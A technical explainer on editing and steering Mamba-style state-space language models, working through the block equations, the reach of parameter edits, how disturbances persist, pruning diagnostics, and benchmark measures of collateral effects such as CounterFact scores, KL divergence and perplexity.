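# Steering state-space language models by editing chosen parameters, and measuring the side effects

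## State-space language models and the ways of steering them

A state-space language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and with each token it updates a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the text so far. The main family is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and looks back over it with an operation called attention, so its memory use and work per token grow with the text, unlike Mamba's. Gu and Dao measured five times the generation throughput of similar-sized transformers. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests, against 59.1% for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer trained on the same data, and 61.7% for the larger Pythia-6.9B.

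A state-space language model's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. People who run a model often want to change one thing about it, such as an outdated fact or the length of document it can handle, but retraining the whole model for that is expensive. Altering only a few parameters might make the change and leave the rest of the model's behavior as it was. Mamba is an appealing model to try this on because some of its smallest parameter groups have functions that are simple to describe, such as controlling how fast memory fades. It is easy to leave the other weights unchanged, but much harder to preserve the rest of the computation, because those weights now work on different inputs.

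### One token through a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks with the same structure. Mamba-2.8b, the largest of the original family, has 64 of them. Every block reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. In this model, each vector is 2,560 numbers long. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write the block this way, which makes it easy to follow a single token through.

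A normalisation step first rescales the token's vector. The input projection then multiplies it by a matrix to produce two vectors of 5,120 numbers each. One goes on to the recurrent state, and each position in that vector is a channel with its own small memory. The other becomes a gate near the end of the block.

A short convolution then uses four learned weights to combine each channel's current value with its values at the three preceding tokens. Applying SiLU, a smooth activation function, to the result gives x_t, where t is the token's position.

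For each token, the block computes B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t from x_t. B_t is a list of 16 numbers that determines how the token enters the state, and C_t is another list of 16 that determines how the block reads the state out. Δ_t has one positive number per channel. To compute it, the block compresses x_t to a short vector, expands that to one number per channel, adds a learned constant, and applies the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which keeps the result above zero. In their line-by-line introduction to the architecture on the Alignment Forum, Danielle and Paulo give the example of a 64-number vector expanded to 2,048 channels.

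Then the state changes:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

and the block reads from it:

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

For a single channel in these equations, the input x_t is one number. h_{t-1} is the 16 numbers the channel carried over from the previous token, and h_t is the 16 it carries forward. A is a list of 16 negative learned constants, the decay parameters. Because Δ_t is positive and A negative, exp(Δ_t A) is a list of 16 fractions between 0 and 1, each of which shrinks one entry of the old state. The second term adds the new token's contribution to the state. In the readout, C_t h_t multiplies the state's 16 entries by the 16 numbers in C_t and adds up the products, while D x_t adds the input, scaled by the learned constant D, directly to the output. All channels share B_t and C_t at a given token, but each has its own Δ_t, A and D.

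The step size appears in both terms of the update, so it controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much weight the new input gets. With A = -1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old entry and gives the new input a weight of 0.01. A step size of 2 keeps about 14% and gives the new input a weight of 2. Gu and Dao describe a very small step size as ignoring the current token and a very large one as resetting the state. They also prove that in the simplest case (one state entry, A = -1, B = 1) their update becomes h_t = (1 - g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, where g_t is between 0 and 1 and is the gate that older recurrent networks used.

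The equations above follow the released code, which differs from Gu and Dao's paper. The paper has a more complicated expression in place of Δ_t B_t and leaves out D. Danielle and Paulo show that the two versions of the write term nearly agree when Δ_t A is small. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) later derived the code's version as a legitimate approximation in its own right.

Even a single layer starts out with a wide range of memory spans, which training then adjusts. Each channel's 16 decay parameters initially run from -1 to -16, and the learned constant puts the step size between 0.001 and 0.1. If step sizes stayed in that range, the slowest entries would take about 690 tokens to lose half their content, and the fastest would take less than one token.

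Finally, the block multiplies each channel's y_t by its gate value, which is computed only from the current token's residual vector. The output projection maps the 5,120 products back to 2,560 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream.

The recurrent state in each block holds 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers, or about 5.2 million across all 64 blocks, regardless of the text's length. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything before it. Earlier text can influence the current token only through that state and, within a few tokens, through the convolution.

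### The parameter groups

The studies in this field refer to parameters by their names in the released code.

| Name in the code | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `in_proj` | What the channels and the gate take from the residual stream |
| `conv1d` | How each channel blends the current token with the three before it |
| `x_proj` | How the token determines B, C and the compressed step-size signal |
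| `dt_proj` (weights) | How that compressed signal expands into a step size per channel |
| `dt_proj.bias` | Each channel's baseline step size, whatever the token |
| `A_log` | How fast each state entry fades at a given step size |
| `D` | How much of a channel's input bypasses the state |
| `out_proj` | What the block adds to the residual stream |

Sharma and colleagues call the two halves of `in_proj` W_a and W_g, and they call `out_proj` W_o.

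Everything in the table stays constant after training. Δ_t, B_t, C_t, the gate and the state itself exist only while the model is processing text, and they differ from token to token. B is therefore not stored, and changing it permanently requires editing the part of `x_proj` that produces it. The decay parameters A are constant, but they act only through exp(Δ_t A), so the rate of forgetting still varies with the token. Gu and Dao gave this as their reason for leaving A fixed, and guessed that a token-dependent A would perform about the same.

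The code stores `A_log` and computes A = -exp(`A_log`), which keeps A negative. Adding a constant to `A_log` therefore multiplies every decay rate by the same factor. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats A as positive and writes the decay as exp(-ΔA), so increasing A means faster forgetting in that paper but slower forgetting under the convention above.

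Much of the model's ability depends on Δ, B and C varying from token to token. Gu and Dao tested this on selective copying, a synthetic task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The Mamba block scored 99.8% with its usual recurrent layer and 56.4% with an older layer whose Δ, B and C were the same at every token. Editing a constant such as `dt_proj.bias` shifts the baseline around which these quantities vary, but the model relies on the variation itself, which is some reason for caution about how predictable the edit's effects will be.

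The parameter groups differ greatly in size. In one block of Mamba-2.8b, `in_proj` holds about 26 million weights and `out_proj` about 13 million, while `A_log` holds 81,920 and `dt_proj.bias` 5,120. Over the whole model, the step-size biases make up roughly 0.01% of the parameters and the decay parameters about 0.2%. These small groups can still have a strong effect because they are part of an update that the model repeats at every token.

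### How a transformer differs

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a separate part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token by itself. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, scores each query against the keys of the tokens before it, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write this as Y = softmax(QKᵀ)V. Attention doesn't compress the earlier keys and values, so the model has to store all of them. The MLP is a couple of matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

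Gu and Dao merged the two jobs into a single repeated block. Two Mamba blocks match the parameter count of one transformer layer, which is why Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks and Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers.

The best-known way of editing facts in a transformer rewrites a matrix in an MLP. Mamba has no MLP, so Sharma and colleagues had to find out which of its projection matrices, if any, could serve the same purpose. Standard attention has no decay parameter or step size, so a transformer has no learned constant that sets how fast it forgets. The nearest equivalent is the position encoding. Engineers extend a transformer's usable context by rescaling the rotation angles that mark token positions. Mamba has no such angles, so Lu and colleagues looked for a comparable control in A.

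The two architectures are mathematically related. Dao and Gu showed that a restricted kind of state-space layer computes (L ∘ QKᵀ)V, where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, C serves as the queries, B as the keys and x as the values. L replaces the softmax used in attention. It is a table holding, for each pair of positions, the product of all the decay factors between them. An old token's influence is therefore an attention-like match score multiplied by the decay factors applied since that token.

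### Later versions and the models in use

That restricted layer is the core of Mamba-2. The original Mamba gives each channel 16 decay rates. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and gives each head one decay rate and one step size. A layer with 5,120 channels and heads of 64 therefore has 80 decay rates instead of 81,920. This leaves fewer and coarser controls, but training is faster and the state can be at least eight times as large. Mamba-2 also computes B, C and the step size in parallel with the main input at the start of the block, so the input projection does what `x_proj` did. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) also describes an extra normalisation before the output projection, added to stabilise the training of larger models.

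Mamba-3, from March 2026, alters the update itself. Lahoti and colleagues add a term for the previous token's input:

h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + β_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + γ_t B_t x_t

Here α_t = exp(Δ_t A), β_t = (1 - λ_t) Δ_t exp(Δ_t A), and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. The model computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the token, and setting it to 1 gives back Mamba-2. The state can rotate as well as shrink. Rotation helps the model track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, because each 1 can turn the state half way round. A state that can only shrink has trouble doing this. A further variant lets each head handle several inputs and outputs at once. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored an average of 1.9 percentage points higher than Mamba-2 on language tests.

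The less conspicuous changes matter more for reusing an edit. Mamba-3 computes A from each token by default and drops the short convolution, so an edit designed for `A_log` or `conv1d` has nothing to act on and would need reworking as an edit to the projections. Mamba-3 also alternates its recurrent blocks with MLP blocks, so transformer-style fact editing again has a natural target.

Most large state-space models in use are hybrids, which mix state-space layers with attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron family is the clearest example. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a stack of mainly Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (sets of alternative MLPs, of which only a few run on any token), with a small number of attention layers. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model in the family has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them per token, and accepts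 up to a million tokens of context. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning followed in the summer of 2026, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the same general layout, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* model card. The vLLM project (2026), which produces a widely used package for running language models, announced support in August, including a faster way to run the Mamba-2 layers. Nemotron 4 Super is due in early 2027, with what NVIDIA calls a "new architecture".

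Other developers have also built hybrid models. Danielle and Paulo mention Jamba, an earlier 52-billion-parameter Mamba-transformer hybrid from AI21 Labs. Lahoti and colleagues cite recent large hybrids built with Mamba-2 or with Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent layer.

Pure state-space models are now mainly research models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Wang and Reid, for example, tested Mamba-1 at 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 at 2.7 billion, two versions of Mamba-3 at 1.5 billion, and one hybrid, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Small pure models are easier to study, but results from them may not carry over to hybrids. In a hybrid, attention's stored keys and values also carry information from earlier text to the current token, so slowing the decay of the recurrent state changes only one of the ways the model remembers. Wang and Reid's combined reading of state and residual stream is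 incomplete for Nemotron because it leaves out what attention has stored.

### Steering, ablation and collateral effects

Suppose a bakery uses a language model to answer its customers. The model learned in training that the shop closes at five, but the shop now closes at six.

A parameter intervention is a lasting change to chosen weights, made by hand, by formula, or by training those weights while freezing the rest. The bakery might alter one projection matrix so that the model answers "six" to every customer until somebody changes the weights back. Sharma and colleagues made such edits by formula. In their example, the edited model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". Lu and colleagues rescaled the decay parameters of trained models to help with long texts, without changing any particular fact.

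Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights untouched. On a day when deliveries fail, the bakery might want more apologetic replies, so its software shifts the residual stream during each reply and stops at the end of the day. Often the software does this by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction v, at some strength s, so the residual vector r becomes r + s·v. A common way to compute v is to record activations on apologetic replies and on curt ones, then subtract the curt average from the apologetic average.

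A state-space model offers a second place to steer, the recurrent state. Wang and Reid edit both places. In one test, they ask the model to name a member of a category and try to change "Canada" to "Brazil". Their edit scales with how strongly the original concept is present in the activations, so it counts as activation steering even though it adds no fixed vector. The update equation also carries an edit to the state forward to later tokens, though its effect fades.

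The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest. Adding the same vector after a given block at every token is arithmetically identical to giving that block's output projection a constant bias. The two methods then differ only in where the change is stored and how easily one can switch it off. Most parameter interventions are not equivalent to adding a fixed vector, because their effect depends on the input that the altered weight multiplies.

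Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their mean, to find out what depends on it. An engineer at the bakery might ablate one block and find that the model can no longer repeat a customer's name from the start of the chat. Wang and Reid work at a finer scale, removing up to ten directions at a time from the residual stream or the state. They count how many previously correct answers stay correct and compare that with the result of removing random directions. Removing a component can do a lot of damage even when that component is a poor place to steer from. If the model can't repeat the name without a block, it depended on something from that block, but doubling the block's output wouldn't necessarily improve its memory for names.

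A collateral effect is any change an intervention causes in behaviour it was not meant to alter. After the bakery's edit, the model might also tell people that the café next door closes at six. Sharma and colleagues test for such effects by checking whether a model still associates Joe Biden with the United States after an edit that associates Macron with England. Steering vectors can have collateral effects too. A vector that makes the model more apologetic may also make it vaguer about prices.

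The definition depends on what the person making the change intended. The intention is fairly clear when the change is to a closing time, but much less clear when it is to the decay parameters, which act on every text the model processes. If rescaling them helps with long documents and slightly alters the answers on short ones, someone needs to have decided beforehand whether the answers on short documents were supposed to stay the same.

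## What the equations imply about the reach of a parameter edit

We can tell from the update equations, without running an experiment, which computations an edit must change. This depends on where the parameter enters the block and what multiplies it there. Editing a constant that multiplies the recurrent state affects how the model processes every text, while editing a weight that multiplies one input feature has an effect only when that feature is present.

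### Where each edit enters the block

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, point out that A and D are the only fixed parameters that appear directly in the state update and readout. Each of a channel's 16 decay parameters in A enters exp(Δ_t A) at every token, so changing one changes how fast one entry of the state fades on every text. The first token is an exception because there is no old state to fade. The channel's other 15 entries stay the same because no entry feeds into another. In the released code, the write term Δ_t B_t x_t also stays the same because A does not appear in it. Changing D alters how much of the current input goes straight to the output at every token and has no effect on the block's state.

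`dt_proj.bias` has a wider reach. It shifts the step size at every token, and all 16 entries of a channel's state share that step size, so changing one number affects how fast the whole state fades and how strongly new input is written to it. When the gate is close to zero at a token, an edit to A, D or the bias barely changes the block's output there, but a changed state can still affect the output at a later token.

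The effect of a projection edit depends on the input. A rank-one edit, the standard tool for rewriting single facts, replaces a matrix W with W + ukᵀ, where u and k are fixed vectors. For an input r, this changes the output by u times k·r, the overlap between r and k. If r and k have length 1 and point the same way, the output shifts by u. If their overlap is 0.5, it shifts by half of u, and if they are perpendicular, it doesn't shift. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to contrast low-rank weight updates with steering vectors, which add the same shift whatever the input.

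Inputs are rarely exactly perpendicular to k. Two random directions in a residual stream of 2,560 numbers typically overlap by about 0.02, so the edit would have about 2% of its full effect on an unrelated input. Real residual vectors aren't random, though, and if most of them share a component with k, the edit acts on nearly every input.

| Edit | When it acts | What it changes in the block |
|---|---|---|
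| One entry of `A_log` | Every token after the first | How fast one state entry of one channel fades |
| One value of `dt_proj.bias` | Every token | Fading and writing in all 16 entries of one channel |
| One value of `D` | Every token | One channel's output, but not the state |
| One channel of `conv1d` | Every token | That channel's input and, through `x_proj`, every channel's B, C and step size |
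| Rank-one, channel half of `in_proj` | When the residual vector overlaps k | Channel inputs and, through `x_proj`, every channel's B, C and step size |
| Rank-one, gate half of `in_proj` | When the residual vector overlaps k | The gate at that token, but not the state |
| Rank-one, `x_proj` | When x_t overlaps k | B, C or the step sizes, depending on u |
| Rank-one, `out_proj` | When the gated channel outputs overlap k | What the block adds to the residual stream, but not its own state |

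The number of weights an edit changes is a poor predictor of how many inputs it affects. A rank-one edit can change every weight of an output projection and still have almost no effect on most inputs. Shifting the step-size biases of the same block changes far fewer parameters but affects how the model processes every token of every text.

### One channel with numbers

For example, a single state entry with A = -1, B = 1 and a step size of 0.1 at every token gains 0.1 from an input of 1. Each later token multiplies what is left by exp(-0.1), or about 0.905. The table compares this baseline with three edits.

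| | Baseline | A halved | Δ halved | Bias raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.251 |
| Amount written | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.251 |
| Share left after 20 tokens | 13.5% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| Amount left after 20 tokens | 0.0135 | 0.0368 | 0.0184 | 0.0016 |
| Level reached if the input stays at 1 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 1.13 |

Halving A and halving Δ slow forgetting equally, but halving Δ also halves every write to the state. The slower forgetting makes up for the weaker write after about 14 tokens. Halving Δ to help with long documents therefore strengthens items older than that in the state, but weakens more recent ones.

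The last row shows a larger difference. With constant input, the state settles where each write exactly replaces what fades, at Δ/(1 - exp(-Δ)) when A is -1. Halving A roughly doubles this level, while halving Δ hardly changes it. Humphries and Midgley's way of writing the update shows why. Under the exact write rule from Gu and Dao's paper, each token moves the state part of the way towards an equilibrium of B_t x_t / |A|. The step size Δ affects only how far the state moves, while A also affects the equilibrium. Editing A can therefore produce a state whose size is outside the range the rest of the block was trained on, which is one reason Lu and colleagues analyse the size of the state before rescaling A.

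The bias edit is more drastic than it looks. A step size of 0.1 corresponds to a value of about -2.25 before the softplus. Adding 1 gives -1.25, which raises the step size to 0.251. After 20 tokens at the faster decay rate, less than 1% of the item is left.

The same bias shift also changes the step size by different proportions at different tokens. Adding 1 to the bias raises a step size of 2 to 2.91, an increase of less than half, while it raised the step size of 0.1 to two and a half times its original value. So no single shift of the bias can halve the step size at every token. To do that, the edit has to multiply Δ after the softplus.

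In a real text the step size varies, so the decay of an old item depends on the sum of the step sizes since the model wrote it. Lu and colleagues write the combined decay as a single exponential of A times that sum. In the baseline channel, one token with a step size of 2 erases as much as 20 ordinary tokens. Halving A also weakens the erasure from such a token, leaving 36.8% of the old state instead of the trained model's 13.5%. If the model uses a large step to clear out the previous topic, the edit leaves more of that topic in the state.

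### Activation changes that are weight edits in disguise

Adding a constant vector to the block's output at every token is equivalent to adding an output bias. Multiplying coordinate i of the output by a constant, such as 5, at every token is exactly equivalent to multiplying row i of `out_proj` by that constant, because the coordinate is a sum of gated channel values, each multiplied by a weight in that row.

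In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe steering a 130-million-parameter Mamba by multiplying 435 activation components at layer 20 by 5 and another 155 by 2. They select these from 768 components, which is also the width of the model's residual stream. If each component is one coordinate of the block's output, scaling 590 rows of one matrix by the same factors would produce an identical model.

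*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the general rule that an activation change folds exactly into a neighbouring linear layer if it is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation vector x by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector b. If the change comes just after a layer that computes Wh + c, that layer's new weights are MW and its new bias is Mc + b. If the change comes just before a linear layer with weights W and bias c, the new weights are WM and the new bias is c + Wb. In Mamba, a change made just after a block's normalisation step can be folded into `in_proj` this way.

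Steering can meet this condition and still depend on the input. Removing a direction v of length 1 from the activations subtracts a different amount from each vector, but the change is affine, with M = I - vvᵀ. Zhu and Khalili prove that steering that follows the gradient of a concept score, a function that measures how strongly the activations express a concept, is affine exactly when the score is a polynomial of degree two or less. A rule that adds v only when the score passes a threshold doesn't meet the condition. Steering only the last token of a prompt doesn't meet it either, because a fixed weight acts on every token.

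*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) also shows that, in transformers, steering after the residual addition is not equivalent to editing the weights just before it. The same is true in Mamba. If r is the residual vector entering the block and o is the block's output before the addition, steering the sum by a factor of 5 gives 5r + 5o, but scaling the output projection by 5 gives r + 5o. The paper reports that MLP outputs made up only 40–70% of the size of the full block output in a small Llama model, so the part that the weight edit misses can be large. Adding a constant vector avoids this problem because the result is the same whether the vector is added to o or to the sum.

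Edits to the recurrent state are harder to convert into parameter edits. Suppose software multiplies a stored state entry by 1.05 after every token. In the worked example, this raises the decay factor from 0.905 to 0.950, almost the same as halving A. But at a token with a step size of 2, the multiplication raises the factor only from 0.135 to 0.142, while halving A raises it to 0.368. No fixed value of A matches the activation edit at both tokens.

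A similar problem arises when a constant h′ is added to the state each time the block reads it. *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this adds C_t h′ to the output. In older state-space layers, C is constant, so the added term is just a bias. Mamba computes a new C_t for each token, so the added term varies from token to token.

### How a disturbance persists

A single change to the state fades along with the rest of the state. Kang and colleagues show that a change to the initial state reaches token t multiplied by all the decay factors up to that point. In the worked channel, less than 0.005% of the change is left after 100 tokens. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that a Mamba block's maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which two nearby runs move apart, is never positive. Small differences therefore don't grow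 exponentially as a block processes more tokens.

Experiments in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) agree with this. After the researchers injected a disturbance into the hidden state, the ordinary decay in Mamba and Mamba-3 shrank it. The paper distinguishes this from error correction because the decay also shrinks correct content.

A parameter edit introduces a new disturbance at every token, so the total doesn't fade away. Humphries and Midgley prove a limit on how large it can become. For two runs of one state entry,

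gap after t tokens ≤ P_t × initial gap + (1 - P_t) × E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ - 1)

P_t is the product of the decay factors so far. M bounds the size of the equilibrium, η is the largest difference in the equilibrium between the runs, and ρ is the largest difference in the logarithm of the step size. The initial gap disappears as P_t shrinks, leaving E, which doesn't depend on text length.

This limit applies directly to a bias edit in a block whose input is unchanged. Raising `dt_proj.bias` by 0.1 gives η = 0 and ρ of at most 0.1, so the state entry moves by at most about 0.21M. Humphries and Midgley construct runs with a gap close to 0.10M, so the limit is within roughly a factor of two of the best possible. For a shift of 1, the formula gives 3.4M, which is useless because two states between -M and M can't be more than 2M apart.

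The theorem uses the exact write rule, though an extension covers the released code if the step size has an upper limit. The theorem doesn't cover edits to A, because A has to be the same in both runs. The bounds for whole blocks are also very loose. In small models trained on financial order-book data, they were over 100,000 times larger than any change found by searching for damaging inputs.

The fading argument doesn't hold between blocks, because later blocks compute their own step sizes, B, C and gates from a residual stream that the edit has changed. If the change raises a later channel's step size from 0.1 to 2 at some token, that channel loses most of its memory at that token. The lost content doesn't come back, even if the disturbance that caused the loss fades within a few tokens.

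Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, measure how far one token's influence extends within a layer. Their Influence Score takes the current output and every later one, multiplies how strongly the token writes (B), how much of the write survives (the decay factors in between) and how strongly the output reads the state (C), and adds up the sizes of these products. The calculation runs backwards from the last token:

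P_k = |C_{k+1}| + |Ā_{k+1}| P_{k+1}

score of token k = |B_k| × (|C_k| + P_k)

Here Ā is the decay factor exp(ΔA), and P_k (unrelated to P_t above) is the total effect that a unit of state left by token k can have on later outputs.

In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the average score in the last third of the layers was 11.4 times that in the first third. In two Mamba models with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 6.7 and 6.3 times as high. Edits to late layers may not have more effect, though, because the score is calculated before the gate and the output projection, either of which could shrink a large state readout. The score also leaves out everything later blocks do with the result, and an early edit passes through more of those blocks.

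The score has other problems as a guide to editing. It treats Δ, B and C as fixed when the token changes, although Mamba computes all three from the token. The score's formula includes the step size Δ in the write, but the published algorithm uses B without it. In the worked channel, halving Δ would nearly double the algorithm's score, even though it makes writes smaller and memory longer, and these two effects almost exactly cancel.

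Mabrok and Zafari also report higher scores for prompts with the critical information at the end, and they recommend putting instructions last. In one of the larger models, the score was 282 with the information at the end and 254 with it at the start. These scores are averages over all the tokens in a sequence, so they don't show that the critical tokens themselves had more influence.

### Exact pruning diagnostics

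For one kind of intervention, it is possible to calculate the damage to a layer's output exactly. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, uses the fact that the 16 state entries of a channel don't interact. If g_t is the gate, entry i contributes

m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}

to the channel's gated output at token t. The output is the sum of these contributions plus g_t D x_t. Pruning an entry means leaving out its contribution.

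Bhattacharya predicts the squared error from pruning any set of entries by first calculating G_ij = Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}, which multiplies the contributions of entries i and j at each token and adds up the products over a stretch of text. The squared error is then the sum of G_ij over all i and j in the set. The pairs matter because contributions can cancel. If two entries contribute 3 and -2 at a token, dropping the first causes a squared error of 9, but dropping both causes a squared error of only 1 (9 + 4 - 6 - 6). In the 4,464 configurations Bhattacharya tested, the predicted and actual errors typically differed by about one part in a million.

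The calculation is exact only within a layer of the original Mamba design. In Mamba-2, a normalisation step after the readout mixes the contributions. In either design, pruning one layer changes the input to the next, so Bhattacharya had to run the whole model to measure the effect on its predictions.

The entries that matter also change with the text. Bhattacharya kept half the entries in each channel, choosing them either once from sample texts or again for each 1,024-token window. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing again for each window gave roughly half the error of the fixed choice. This comparison favored the per-window choice, which was based on the same text used for scoring. Choosing from the first half of a window and testing on the second still recovered about a fifth to a quarter of the improvement in predictions. The entries whose importance changed most were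 the slow-fading ones, which are also the obvious targets for anyone trying to lengthen a model's memory.

Replacing B_t with its average removed most of this variation, while doing the same to Δ_t removed almost none. This doesn't show that step-size edits are safe, because the experiment removed only the token-to-token variation in Δ and kept its average level, which is what a bias edit changes.

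Menezes and Kyrillidis's *GHOST* (2026), a pruning method for Mamba-2, chooses one fixed set of entries so as to minimise the expected output error on sample texts. When Bhattacharya ran the released code, it silently pruned nothing on machines with Mamba's fast routines installed, so anyone testing for side effects there would have found none. With that bug fixed, removing half the state of a 780-million-parameter model raised perplexity from 8.07 to 8.77.

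The equations alone can't tell us whether unrelated tasks use the directions that an edit affects. We can compute k·r for any input, but what the model learned determines whether prompts about cooking overlap with a direction chosen for a fact about France. A large overlap may also be harmless if later blocks ignore the change. Bhattacharya's results show how much the effects can vary between tasks. Keeping a fixed half of the state entries cut a 790-million-parameter Mamba's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 63% to 41%. The same amount of pruning had almost no effect on PIQA and ARC-easy, which ask short questions about everyday physics and school science, so testing on those alone would have missed the loss.

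## How collateral effects are measured

Whether a change looks harmless depends heavily on the measure used, as Bhattacharya's pruning results show. Most measures of collateral effects come from research on editing facts in transformers, and others come from research on compression, which aims for a smaller model that behaves like the original.

### Scores from fact-editing benchmarks

The standard benchmark is CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it together with ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact with a rank-one edit. One of these edits makes English, rather than French, the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. If o is the true answer (French) and o* the inserted one (English), the basic scores are:

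- Efficacy (ES): the share of edits after which P(o*) > P(o) on the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalisation (PS): the share of paraphrased prompts on which P(o*) > P(o).
- Specificity (NS): the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which P(o) > P(o*). Montesquieu's native language, for instance, should still be French.

A combined score takes their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS). Sharma and colleagues use the same four numbers for Mamba.

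The harmonic mean drops sharply when one score is very low, but much less when a score falls moderately. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, a transformer, and measured 99.3% efficacy, 93.4% generalisation and 69.0% specificity, which give a combined score of 85.0. Before the edits, the model's specificity was 89.5%. If it had stayed at that level, the combined score would have been 93.9, so a loss of about 20 points on neighbouring facts lowered the combined score by only about 9 points.

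Specificity is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score. Papers often describe it as the share of untargeted answers that stay the same, but many implementations measure the share that are correct. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, Suresh and Hariharan found that 2,000 edits raised the specificity of Qwen2.5-3B from 37% to 46%. The score rose because the edits must have changed many untargeted answers.

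CounterFact's version also compares only two possible answers. Suppose the unedited model gives French a probability of 0.80, English 0.01 and all other words 0.19, and an edit changes these to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. The prompt still passes because French is more likely than English, even though other words now have most of the probability.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found another gap by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, this lowered specificity after a ROME edit from 79% to 33%. The extra sentence is itself a distraction, since the unedited model also dropped from 83% to 63%, but that accounts for less than half of the fall. The ranking of methods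 also changed. MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers and many simultaneous edits, fell from first place at 82% to 40%, behind simple fine-tuning of one layer at 54%.

RippleEdits, a smaller benchmark, divides nearby facts more finely. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) defines relation specificity as a test of facts about independent relations, and preservation as a test of whether other valid answers to the edited question survive, such as a person's existing siblings when an edit adds one. In a test of 100 single edits in *SUIT* (2025), MEMIT scored 7% on preservation and 22% on relation specificity, while the newer AlphaEdit scored 100% and 60%. Scores of this kind are easy to compare wrongly because they may be averages over different sets of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*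 (2026), for example, reports RippleEdits scores only for edits that passed an initial check, which left between 18 and 99 cases depending on the condition.

### Comparing whole predictions

KL divergence takes every possible next token into account:

KL(P ‖ P*) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

P is the original model's prediction and P* is the edited model's. KL is usually averaged over all positions in some unrelated text. In the French example, KL is about 0.85 if we treat the other words as one. KL can be computed on any text because it doesn't require correct answers, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. The average can also hide a rare failure. If an edit produces a KL of 5 at one token in a thousand and changes nothing else, the average is 0.005.

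KL figures are also hard to compare. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counted how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 transformers. For small disturbances, KL grows with the square of the disturbance, while the number of changed tokens grows roughly in proportion to it, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the number of changes. The number of changes for a given KL also varied about fourfold between models and texts.

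Total variation, ½ Σ_w |P(w) − P*(w)|, is 0.60 in the French example. It converts more directly to the share of top tokens that change. Across Felicio's copies, that share was typically 1.05 times the total variation. None of these copies had been edited to change a fact, so the ratio may differ for a rank-one edit that acts strongly on a few inputs.

Perplexity is exp(−average log P(actual next token)). It measures how well a model predicts text, so an edited model can have the same perplexity as the original while making different predictions. For example, if the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the edited model gives them 0.25 and 1, both models have a perplexity of 2. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, point out that symmetric noise added to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise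 is.

If an edit is meant to help with long documents, we also need to measure perplexity at the context length the model was trained on. An edit can easily improve perplexity a lot at 64,000 tokens and still worsen it slightly at 2,000, where most users may be working.

### Seventy changed answers and a one-point loss

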